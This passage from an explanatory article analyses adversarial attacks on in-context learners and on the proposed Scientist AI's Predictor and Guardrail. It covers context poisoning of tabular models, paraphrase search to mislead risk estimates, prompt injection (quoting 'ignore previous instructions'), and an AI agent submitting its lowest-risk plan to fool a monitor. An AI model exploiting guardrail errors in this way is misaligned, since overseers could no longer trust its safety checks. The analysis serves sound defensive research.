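For contamination with α below about 29%, the researchers proved that the loss at the true parameters is at most (α + α²)/λ + ρ² above the lowest possible loss. With λ = 1, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, this bound is 0.15. The true parameters therefore fit almost as well as the best ones, but other parameters may too, and the bound does not directly limit the error in the estimate. The method is also neither Bayesian nor amortized. It measures uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and refits the parameters.

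### Which attacker does each guarantee cover?

| Attacker's change | Score matching | Minimum-distance summaries | Robust optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a few observations with anything | Proven limit on the effect | Good test results, weak theorem | Proven limit on the loss |
| Moves every observation slightly | No guarantee | No guarantee | Limit that grows with the size of the move |
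| Deletes genuine observations | No guarantee | No guarantee | Covered if the remaining data stay close to the model |
| Alters a single image or recording | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Duplicating an observation is a special case of adding one, so the guarantees for arbitrary outliers cover it. They are less useful for duplicates because they establish only that the effect is finite. Duplicating the data from a few homes could still reverse a close decision.

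The last row describes most of the attacks on inference networks in earlier sections. All three defenses need many independent observations, most of them uncorrupted, so that the corrupted ones stand out. A neuroscientist with one voltage trace has a single observation, made of 200 interdependent readings, and no other traces to compare it with.

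## Do models that read their evidence and questions as a prompt fail the same way?

Some newer networks take a whole dataset as a single input. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can read a list of labeled examples and predict the label of a new case without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning and the examples the context. An attacker can alter either the new case or the examples.

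### Why in-context learning is amortized inference

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks. Their training works as follows.

1. Draw a random rule from a prior and use it to generate a set of labeled cases.
2. Hide the label y of one case x, and give the network x together with the remaining examples D.
3. Adjust the network to lower −log q(y|x, D).
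4. Repeat with a new rule and a new dataset.

This is the loss of a neural posterior estimator, with the hidden label in place of the parameters and the pair (x, D) in place of the data. Its average is lowest when q equals the exact posterior prediction p(y|x, D), which averages over all the rules in the prior, weighted by how well they explain D. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the method as moving the computation needed for learning into a single training phase that serves any number of later datasets. As before, the loss barely constrains the network on inputs that the prior would almost never generate.

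### One altered example in a linear regression

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, trained transformers on random regression tasks. Each task has 40 examples with 20 features, and each label is an exact weighted sum of the features. The simplest model they studied has one layer and predicts

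ŷ = (1/M) Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ W x_q

where x_q is the new case, M is the number of examples and W is a learned matrix. Each example adds one term to the sum, and nothing limits how large that term can be. An attacker who replaces one example can therefore work out the term that produces any desired prediction. Anwar and colleagues proved that this succeeds with probability 1 at every stage of training. The attacker can draw the new example's features at random and choose its label, or fix any nonzero label and choose the features.

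The theorem does not limit the size of the change. If W is the identity matrix, a typical label has a size of about 4.5, and moving the prediction by that much with randomly drawn features takes a label of about 40, which is an obvious outlier. Exact inference with Gaussian noise has the same weakness, as the earlier example with 99 measurements showed. Anwar and colleagues say that ordinary least squares does too, so the theorem does not reveal a flaw specific to transformers.

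Anwar and colleagues also attacked larger transformers. With an eight-layer model, they could bring the prediction close to the target by using gradient search to change the features of one example, while changing only labels generally took several examples. They then gave the altered data to least squares, which is exact on the clean tasks. The transformers and least squares disagreed much more on data crafted against the transformers than on data crafted against least squares, so the transformers probably have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

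Attacks transferred well between small transformers but poorly between large ones, even when the large ones differed only in their random starting weights. An attacker who can't see a large model's weights would therefore have a harder time.

Adversarial training made the models more resistant to attack. Models trained against three altered examples also resisted seven, and using adversarial training only briefly at the end worked about as well as using it throughout. It reduced accuracy somewhat when the attacks changed labels and very little when they changed features. Longer contexts protected against a fixed number of altered examples but not against a fixed proportion.

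Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved how far adversarial training can go when the attacker alters the new case and leaves the examples clean. Each task has two classes, centred at μ and −μ with the same covariance Σ, and the tasks differ by a random rotation. On clean data, the best rule weights the inputs by Σ⁻¹μ. Against an attacker who can move the case a fixed distance, the best weights are

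(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where τ grows with that distance. This is the rule one would use if every input carried extra noise of variance τ. A sufficiently deep linear transformer with adversarial training approaches the lowest possible error under attack, even on tasks it has never seen. Ordinary training can't achieve this with any amount of data.

The robust rule can be much less accurate than the ordinary rule on clean data. Suppose one input has class means of ±1 and standard deviation 1, and another has means of ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.01. The ordinary rule relies almost entirely on the second input and is nearly always right, but an attack of length 0.2 makes it nearly always wrong. The robust rule errs about 15% of the time on clean data and 20% under attack.

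### Small changes to a row of a table

TabPFN and TabICL apply in-context learning to tables with numerical or categorical columns, after training mostly on synthetic data. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked both models in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, using credit applications, possible phishing addresses, and intensive-care records. The attack combines gradient steps with an evolutionary search and keeps the altered row plausible by, for example, not allowing a negative salary.

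Of the two defenses compared, adversarial fine-tuning changes the network's weights, while the other keeps the weights fixed and replaces rows in the context with attacked versions that keep their correct labels. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack on the class of rows that the attacker tried to get misclassified. XGBoost and STG are conventional models trained separately on each dataset.

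| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 60% → 9% | 97% → 25% | 71% → 31% |
| TabPFN, fine-tuned | 63% → 12% | 97% → 31% | 73% → 31% |
| TabPFN, attacked rows in context | 60% → 41% | 96% → 69% | 71% → 52% |
| XGBoost | 68% → 10% | 97% → 16% | 80% → 36% |
| STG | 66% → 53% | 93% → 57% | 78% → 64% |

The altered context probably works because it gives the network evidence about what attacked rows look like. But the reported accuracies under attack are likely too high, because the main experiments used only 100 search rounds. When Djilani and colleagues raised the number of rounds from 50 to 200 on the phishing data, the undefended networks' accuracy more than halved.

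They also gave no comparison with random noise. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) includes one for network-traffic data. The attacker saw only the model's output probabilities, trained a small network to imitate them, and attacked the imitation. On one dataset, changes of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature fooled TabPFN in 54 percentage points more cases than random changes of the same size. On another, with changes of up to 0.5 standard deviations, TabICL was fragile even without an attacker, since random noise fooled it almost as often as the attack did. XGBoost was also vulnerable to the optimized attack, so this weakness is not specific to in-context learning.

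### Forged rows in the context

An attacker can poison the context without gradients or access to the model. Alparslan (2026, *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*) replaced one row in contexts of up to 2,400 rows with an exact copy of the case to be predicted, but with the wrong label. Across 30 datasets, this reversed an average of 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%, respectively. Copies with the true label reversed almost none. Performance on other rows hardly changed, so someone monitoring overall performance would miss the attack.

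Alparslan argues that the networks reason soundly from forged evidence, because their predictions follow the copy's label, change more often with more copies, and withstand a single copy if the context already contains a genuine duplicate. But a network that overreacted to the copy could show the same pattern. How far a prediction should move depends on how strong the evidence from the other rows was. In the cases where one copy reversed the prediction, TabPFN had originally given the wrong label an average probability of 11%. If that estimate rested on evidence worth ten observations of identical rows, one copy with the wrong label should raise it to 19%. It should pass 50% only if the earlier evidence was worth less than about 1.3 observations. Alparslan did not compare the networks with an exact posterior, so nobody knows how much of the effect is error. The same forged row had very different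 effects on conventional models, reversing 99% of a random forest's predictions and 2% of a logistic regression's.

A check for duplicates of the case found every forged row and falsely flagged about 2% of clean cases, but it would miss a near-copy.

Where wrong labels fall matters more than how many there are. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) flipped 35% of the labels at random and found that TabPFN still ranked cases as well as before. Nassiri and colleagues altered only ten of 2,000 rows, giving them an extreme value in certain features and the label "benign". TabPFN then classified malicious traffic with the same extreme values as benign 96% of the time, and TabICL did so 99.7% of the time. This too could be a reasonable inference, since those ten rows were the only evidence about such values. Nassiri and colleagues also filled up to 20% of the context with genuine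 rows from near the boundary between the classes, which had no systematic effect. However, they picked those rows by a fixed rule, whereas Naveiro and colleagues searched for the most damaging selection in their deletion attacks.

A model is more clearly in error when its predictions change in response to something that carries no information, such as the order of a table's columns. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* that reordering columns could change accuracy by up to eight percentage points. Disabling the parts of TabPFN and TabICL that encode column position completely removed the effect of certain reorderings, with no loss of accuracy.

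### Probabilities under rewording

Reordering columns has no size to compare with ε, but it should leave the answer unchanged. The same is true of rewording a question. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked language models for the probability of future events. A question and its paraphrase should get the same probability, and the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. They measured violations by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For probabilities p and p′, this is

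V = −2 log[√(p p′) + √((1 − p)(1 − p′))]

Here p′ is the forecast for the paraphrase, or one minus the forecast for the negation. V is zero when p = p′. When p and p′ are 50% and 60%, V is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for a violation.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, exceeded the threshold on 53% to 56% of paraphrase pairs and 52% to 58% of negation pairs, depending on the source of the questions. The average violation for paraphrases was 0.06 to 0.07, about what a model would get by forecasting 50% for one phrasing and 75% for the other. Some of this inconsistency may be random, since a model's forecasts for the same question can also vary from run to run.

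A language model wrote these paraphrases and negations, and a second model call checked them. Nobody searched for the wording that would change a forecast most, though Paleka and colleagues suggest doing so in future work.

They also tried to repair the forecasts by asking related questions and adjusting the answers to agree with each other. The adjusted forecasts can still disagree. For example, if a question gets 50%, its paraphrase 60% and a paraphrase of that 70%, the adjusted forecasts for the first two are about 55% and 65%. Repeating the procedure reduced violations further, but only on the kinds of check it used, and it did not reliably make the forecasts more accurate. Forecasts can pass these checks without being accurate, since a forecaster who always answers 50% passes both the paraphrase and negation checks.

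Several measurements from 2026 found smaller effects, though mostly on outputs other than probabilities:

- *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) compared language models' estimates with exact posteriors. Ordinary paraphrases had little effect, and irrelevant additions shifted the models' output distributions by an average of 0.05 to 0.07 in total variation. Reordering the evidence without changing its information was not harmless.
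- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolor left out in the rain. Four models' choices showed no reliable average shift.
- *KairosAgent* (2026) paraphrased the text descriptions given to a time-series forecaster, and its mean squared error changed by at most 0.002.
- *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) gave five models four wordings of each prompt while varying how much pressure the user put on the model to change its answer. On the log-odds scale, results varied about half as much between wordings as between levels of pressure.

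Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer options in a multiple-choice test for a small language model. In Spanish, 126 answers changed in one direction and 124 in the other, so accuracy moved by only 0.1 percentage points.

All of these studies tested a few rewordings per item and did not search for harmful ones. If one rewording in 10,000 badly misled a model, a test with one rewording for each of 262 prompts would have less than a 3% chance of including a harmful one.

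### Sameness of meaning in place of distance

For text, the attacker's problem becomes

maximize KL(q(·|x) || q(·|x′)) over all x′ that mean the same as x

Rewording a prompt is in one respect a cleaner test than attacking a continuous signal. A small change to a measurement can legitimately change the exact posterior, but a rewording that preserves the meaning and adds no evidence should not. Any change in the model's answer after such a rewording is therefore the model's error, even when nobody can compute the correct answer.

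It is hard to decide which texts belong in the set. Counting altered characters works poorly, because adding "not" reverses a question while a complete rewrite can keep its meaning. Researchers have to rely on human judges or language models instead. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* used four separate judgments: whether the meaning stayed the same, whether the task's constraints were preserved, whether the English was natural, and whether the wording had really changed. An attacker could look for rewordings that such judges wrongly accept.

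The search also works differently, because projected gradient descent relies on small steps and there is no text halfway between two words. Gradients can suggest promising substitutions, but the attacker must then test actual sentences. A question with 20 words and three acceptable choices for each has about 3.5 billion versions. The Fisher information with respect to the input has no direct counterpart for text, because it describes arbitrarily small changes. The penalty based on it could make a model less sensitive to changes in the numerical vectors that represent words, but it would not guarantee similar answers to two sentences with the same meaning.

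A reworded question may also contain real evidence. "Will the bridge finally reopen by June?" asks about the same event as "Will the bridge reopen by June?", but "finally" suggests earlier delays, so a forecaster might reasonably lower the probability. Even neutral wording can be informative if the person asking knows something about the answer. A tester can limit this problem by having a program choose the wording at random and telling the model so, because the choice then carries no information about the event.

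## What happens when users or adversaries choose the questions a scientist AI answers?

People who use a question-answering system choose their own wordings, and many of them care what the answer is, whereas a tester can pick wordings at random. The scientist AI is a question-answering system proposed by LawZero, a nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as a highly intelligent system with few means of acting and no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalize the design and argue that it would be accurate and safe. Their paper contains proofs and informal arguments but no experiments, so it does not measure how such a network behaves under attack.

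### The Predictor and the Guardrail

The system deals in statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A question consists of a statement y and a context x that the system takes as true. The exact answer is the posterior probability

P_n(y|x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

where D_n is a fixed set of n training records and P₀ is a prior that favors simple causal explanations. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so the developers would train a neural network, the Predictor, to output an approximation Q(y|x). It is an amortized inference network whose input is a question instead of a measurement.

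Unlike ordinary training text, most of the records state only that a particular source said something at a particular time. Direct measurements, the results of computations, and proven statements appear as plain claims, without a source. Hypotheses also appear in this form, so that someone can ask whether a claim is true and not only what people say about it.

The Predictor can answer in a single pass. In a slower mode, a second network called the Explainer proposes statements that might be relevant to the answer, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements, and the system averages its answers over several sets of them.

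Before the system releases an answer q, the Guardrail uses the same Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a harmful event H, which the designers specify. It computes

Δ = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, withhold q)

and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and c is the context, which can include earlier questions. If releasing an answer raises the estimated probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.7. A Guardrail with α = 0.5 withholds that answer, and one with α = 1 releases it. Because the harm estimate comes from the Predictor, an input that makes the Predictor underestimate harm also weakens the Guardrail.

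### What the accuracy claims cover

The training loss J is an average over questions drawn from the training query distribution, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when Q equals the exact posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues require that safety questions, which are the Guardrail's queries about H, make up at least a share τ of that distribution. Their average loss is therefore at most J/τ. If J is 0.0001 nats and safety questions make up 1% of the distribution, their average loss is at most 0.01 nats. But for a single question that training would draw once in a billion times, the same calculation gives a bound of 100,000 nats, which is too high to be useful.

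The main accuracy claim assumes that, as training continues, the Predictor's error shrinks towards zero on all but a vanishing share of the questions people ask in deployment. From this, Bengio and colleagues prove that confident mistakes become rare. For example, the share of questions to which the Predictor assigns a probability below 5% when the exact posterior is above 10% falls to zero. They acknowledge that a network with finite training may still be overconfident on some questions. They also leave adversarial queries outside the paper's scope, along with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads.

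The proof assumes that deployment questions come from one fixed distribution. An attacker's questions depend on the network, because the attacker searches for questions the current version gets wrong and searches again after retraining. The share of questions the network gets wrong under a fixed distribution can therefore fall towards zero while an attacker still finds one in every version.

Unlimited training would leave no bad questions, because the paper limits question length and so makes the number of possible questions finite. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different 100-token questions, and training can sample almost none of them.

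### One bad question in 10,000

Suppose that the Predictor answers one question in 10,000 badly, with a loss of 10 nats, and all the others perfectly. The average loss is then only 0.001 nats, and a user who asks three ordinary questions a day would meet a bad answer about once in nine years. Someone who draws 10,000 questions independently from the same distribution finds at least one with probability

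1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

After about 46,000 questions, the probability is 99%. A program could send that many within hours.

A search that uses earlier answers to choose later questions needs far fewer questions than random tries do. Suppose a question has 13 places where either of two equivalent words would do, giving 8,192 versions, and each choice shifts the log-odds by its own fixed amount. A random try has a 1 in 8,192 chance of hitting the most misleading version. A searcher who asks the original question and then changes one word at a time learns all 13 effects in 14 questions, and can then write the most misleading version directly.

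In a real network the effects of different words interact, so the search would take longer. But the Predictor returns a probability instead of a yes or no, so an attacker can tell from even a small shift whether a change helped. Rounding the released probabilities would hide some of this information, but it would also make the answers less useful to users who need to tell small risks apart.

### Selection without malice

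The choice of questions can matter even when nobody intends harm. An engineer who needs a low risk estimate to get a project approved might keep rephrasing the question until the answer looks right. In this example, the true posterior risk is 5%, and each wording gives an estimate whose log-odds are off by an independent random error with mean zero. The table shows the typical lowest estimate for two sizes of error.

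| Wordings tried | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

With the larger error, the lowest of 1,000 errors is typically about −3.2. That moves the log-odds from −2.9 to −6.2, so a risk of one in 20 looks like one in 500. The result is the same if 1,000 people each ask once and only the most reassuring answer circulates.

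The typical gap between paraphrases that Paleka and colleagues measured in 2024 implies errors with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 or more, which is not far from 1. Several of the 2026 measurements found smaller effects of rewording, so the right-hand column may fit newer models better. Errors that all wordings share would not contribute to the selection effect, because rephrasing doesn't change them.

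If the Predictor matched the exact posterior and the wording carried no evidence, all 1,000 wordings would return 5%, so choosing among them would make no difference. With an imperfect Predictor, someone who knows that an estimate was the lowest of 1,000 can correct for that selection. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the surrounding software would have to record the earlier attempts and include them in the context.

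An AI agent may also choose the questions. Bengio, in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, suggests using scientist AIs to monitor AI agents and reject dangerous inputs or outputs. An agent that drafts 1,000 plans and submits the one with the lowest estimated risk selects for the monitor's errors in the same way, even if it is not trying to deceive anyone.

### The argument that dangerous networks are rare

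Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. Their safety theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues sort randomly initialized networks into narrow bands by training loss and define R as the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. The proof takes only a few lines once one assumes that a finite C exists, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that the product of R and C is small. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a network for what happens after it answers, and so gives dangerous networks no advantage.

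Their example is a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 manipulative messages to each, and the Guardrail would have to misjudge every message as safe. If 1% of the networks in a band misjudge any given message, and the errors are independent, the share that misjudge all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. The 1% is only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

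The calculation estimates how many networks fail on all 10,000 messages when the messages are fixed in advance. The answer is very different if someone can keep rewording each message until it passes, a case the paper does not cover. Suppose that every network misjudges a random 1% of the possible wordings of each message. Each message then takes 100 attempts on average, and all 10,000 take about a million. If each message has 2,000 possible wordings, the chance that a network correctly judges every wording of at least one message is only about one in 50,000.

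Under these assumptions, almost every network contains the errors that the harm requires, scattered among many correct judgments. Someone can cause the harm by choosing wordings that trigger those errors, even if the network has no hidden goal and training isn't biased towards dangerous networks. The figure of 10^−20,000 therefore doesn't apply once someone can choose the inputs after the network has been trained. Such an attack might not work in practice, because real errors would be less evenly spread and a million attempts would be easy to notice.

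Bengio and colleagues also offer a geometric argument that treats a network's errors on all questions as a single direction in a space with one dimension per question. In the simplest case, they assume that every direction is equally likely. If 10,000 out of a million questions matter for the harm, those 10,000 typically account for 1% of the total squared error. The probability that they account for at least half is below 10^−138,000. The paper's own formula gives an even smaller number because it has the two inputs to a divergence in the wrong order, but the corrected formula still supports the argument.

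The assumption about directions is harder to defend. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. The dangerous error in the earlier two-input example lay in such a direction. For text, the equivalent is probably odd wordings that are almost never sampled in training.

### Does the theorem already include hostile users?

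One reply is that the paper's measure of danger covers the entire deployment. It compares the exact posterior probability of H if the guarded Predictor is deployed with the probability if the system withholds everything. Both probabilities account for what users will do, so if the training data suggest that hostile users would find and exploit a network's errors, that network counts as dangerous and the theorem still holds.

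The reply is correct, but the difficulty is now showing that R is small. The argument for a tiny R was that few networks make the required errors together. If hostile users can exploit 90% of the networks in some band, R is at least 0.9 and the bound is useless. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate R for a deployment with hostile users.

The forecast is also limited by the training records. The exact posterior captures what someone could reasonably anticipate from them, which may not include a new method of attack. A network vulnerable to that attack could then count as safe.

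The theorem also does little to show whether the Guardrail would be adequate with a perfect Predictor. Bengio and colleagues list the Guardrail's adequacy as a separate assumption, because many releases that are acceptable one at a time could add up. Suppose that α is 0.1 and a user gets 100 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of harm by 0.09. If the effects add, the log-odds rise by 9, which would raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 0.8%. They suggest spreading a fixed risk budget over all the releases. That would limit the total, but a hostile user could then use up the budget and leave other people without answers.

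Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous networks within a loss band, and note that this search can refute the claim that R is small but can't prove it. If testers attacked 20 independently trained networks and broke none, the share of such networks they could break might still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, and more skilled attackers might break more.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the completely adversarial case is "hopeless" because there will always be some way past a guardrail. For AI agents, he proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit places where the guardrail is unreliable. This requires a developer who controls both, so it can't be used with human users or other people's agents. He also said that the mathematical guarantee covers harm the AI would do of its own accord, but not harm by people who use it for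 bad ends.

### The defenses built into the design

Bengio and colleagues expect the system to be partly robust to adversarial queries, prompt injection and data poisoning, largely because it records text as something a person wrote. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system records that the page's author wrote them, and the Predictor's task does not involve obeying them. Similarly, in an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe is evidence that the company said so, not proof that the product is safe. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, flooding the internet with claims that the Earth is flat would mainly improve the network's model of the people who make them.

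How well this works depends on what the model assumes about sources. Suppose a product has a 5% prior risk of being harmful, and ten reviews call it safe. A reviewer would write this with probability 80% if the product were safe and 40% if it were harmful. Ten independent reviews reduce the risk to about 0.005%. If one person wrote all ten, they should count as one review, which reduces the risk only to 2.6%. A model that assigns even a 10% prior probability to a single author estimates the risk at 1.2%, much closer to the 2.6% figure.

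Exact inference can therefore resist this kind of poisoning if the model allows for the possibility, much as a heavy-tailed noise model resists outliers. But a trained network may still weigh the labeled reviews incorrectly, especially if an attacker has chosen their wording. Bengio and colleagues also concede that their scheme doesn't rule out attacks that systematically affect the training distribution, or attacks on the labeling software.

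The Predictor answers as if the context in a question were true, so attribution doesn't help when the question contains a false premise. "Given that inspectors approved the valve, how likely is a leak?" has a correct answer even if no inspector saw the valve. As in the evasion attacks on Bayesian models, the error is in the input rather than the inference. The surrounding software could instead record the premise as something the user said, which would leave the Predictor to estimate how likely it is to be true.

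Explicit explanations could expose some errors, since a person can read the proposed steps and the Predictor has to assign a probability to each. But the Explainer is itself an amortized network that reads the same question, so a crafted question might change which explanations it proposes. The Explainer can also omit a relevant explanation by chance, without an attacker. Suppose a machine is dangerous only if a part is corroded, which has a 5% probability, and each sample draws the part's state at random. With 20 samples, there is a 36% chance that none includes corrosion, in which case the averaged answer shows no danger. Training penalizes explanations that are inconsistent with each other, but only on average over the training questions.

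Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the component that generates explanations can safely produce misleading arguments if the component that estimates probabilities evaluates them neutrally. But an estimator that does not favor any outcome can still be wrong about an unusual argument. For example, image classifiers do not favor any outcome, yet small perturbations to an image can make them mislabel it.

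The third built-in defense is to abstain. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would also estimate how reliable its answers are, and could reject questions it was unlikely to answer reliably. That should help with questions that are hard but not adversarial. It may not work against crafted inputs, because *Attacking Bayes* showed that attackers could also defeat detectors that relied on uncertainty.

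A fixed safety margin doesn't depend on detecting anything, but it can block acceptable projects. Suppose that nothing with a true risk above 5% should pass, and that users may try 1,000 wordings, with errors of standard deviation 1 in log-odds. The system would have to reject every estimate above about 0.2% to stop a typical search. A user who asks once about a project with a true risk of 1% would then usually be refused. Bengio and colleagues also point out that their rule treats withholding approval as the cautious choice, which is wrong when doing nothing is also risky, as it can be for a doctor choosing a treatment.

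For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest it may be enough to accept only questions in the plain factual form and bar those about how people or other agents would behave. A second instance of the system would filter out such questions and any others whose answers are likely to cause harm. These limits would make many kinds of misuse harder. But a second instance with the same training may share the first one's errors, just as the normalizing flows in the ensemble shared errors. *AI Safety* recommends adding different and partly independent controls, which would reduce that problem.

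### Which tested defenses could carry over?

Developers could replace the Fisher penalty with one that penalizes the Predictor for giving different answers to paraphrases. This would suit the design better in one respect, because it would not bias a perfect network. Two wordings with the same meaning should have the same exact posterior, so that posterior would remain the best possible answer, as the design requires.

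Bengio and colleagues already propose using paraphrases and translations to test whether the network interprets statements as intended. To make the network resist attackers who search for paraphrases that mislead it, training would also have to include the most damaging ones an attack can find. This training would need a reliable way to decide which sentences are equivalent, because wrongly treating two sentences as equivalent would teach the network to ignore a real difference.

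The design also restricts how developers could learn from attacks. No training signal may depend on the consequences of deploying the Predictor, so developers couldn't collect successful attacks from users and immediately adjust the network to stop them. They could only add observations from deployment to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records. This rule seems to allow attacks that developers generate themselves from the fixed training data. Developers could also tighten the Guardrail's threshold at any time, since the Guardrail is outside the Predictor.

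Averaging over rewordings is simpler, because it needs no retraining. Suppose a program rewrites each question in 100 ways and averages the log-odds. If the errors are independent with standard deviation 1, the error of the average has standard deviation 0.1. A user who picks the best of 1,000 original wordings can then lower a 5% estimate only to about 3.7%, compared with 0.2% without averaging. But if half the variance comes from something in the user's wording that survives the rewriting, the lowest estimate is still about 0.5%. An attacker can also search against the average itself, although using fresh random rewordings for every question would make the search results noisier. Using the highest of the 100 estimates would be more cautious than averaging, but it would make a true risk of 0.5% look like about 6%.

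Scoring an answer against the model is much harder here than in gravitational-wave astronomy, because nobody has a computable prior and likelihood for arbitrary statements in English. The remaining option is to check whether the Predictor's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose it gives a 0.2% probability of a leak, given a certain inspection report. In response to separate questions, it gives a 5% probability of a leak before taking the report into account, and a probability of such a report of 40% if there is a leak and 60% if there isn't. Bayes' rule then gives a 3.4% probability of a leak given the report, so at least one of the four answers must be wrong.

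This check would catch an attack that distorts only one answer. It would miss errors that are consistent with each other, and an attacker who knows which questions the check uses could look for an input that produces such errors. Some subjects allow an outside check that doesn't depend on the Predictor's probability. A program can verify a formal proof or run a piece of code, and a simulator can test a claim about a physical system.

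The most effective remedy for selection without malice is to fix the wording before seeing any answer, or to have a program choose it, so that there is only one estimate. When people need to ask repeatedly, a log of every attempt lets others see whether an estimate was the first or the lowest of 1,000. Neither measure stops an attacker who prepares a question in advance on a similar network. It is uncertain whether that question would work on the real system, since attacks transferred poorly between the large transformers that Anwar and colleagues tested.
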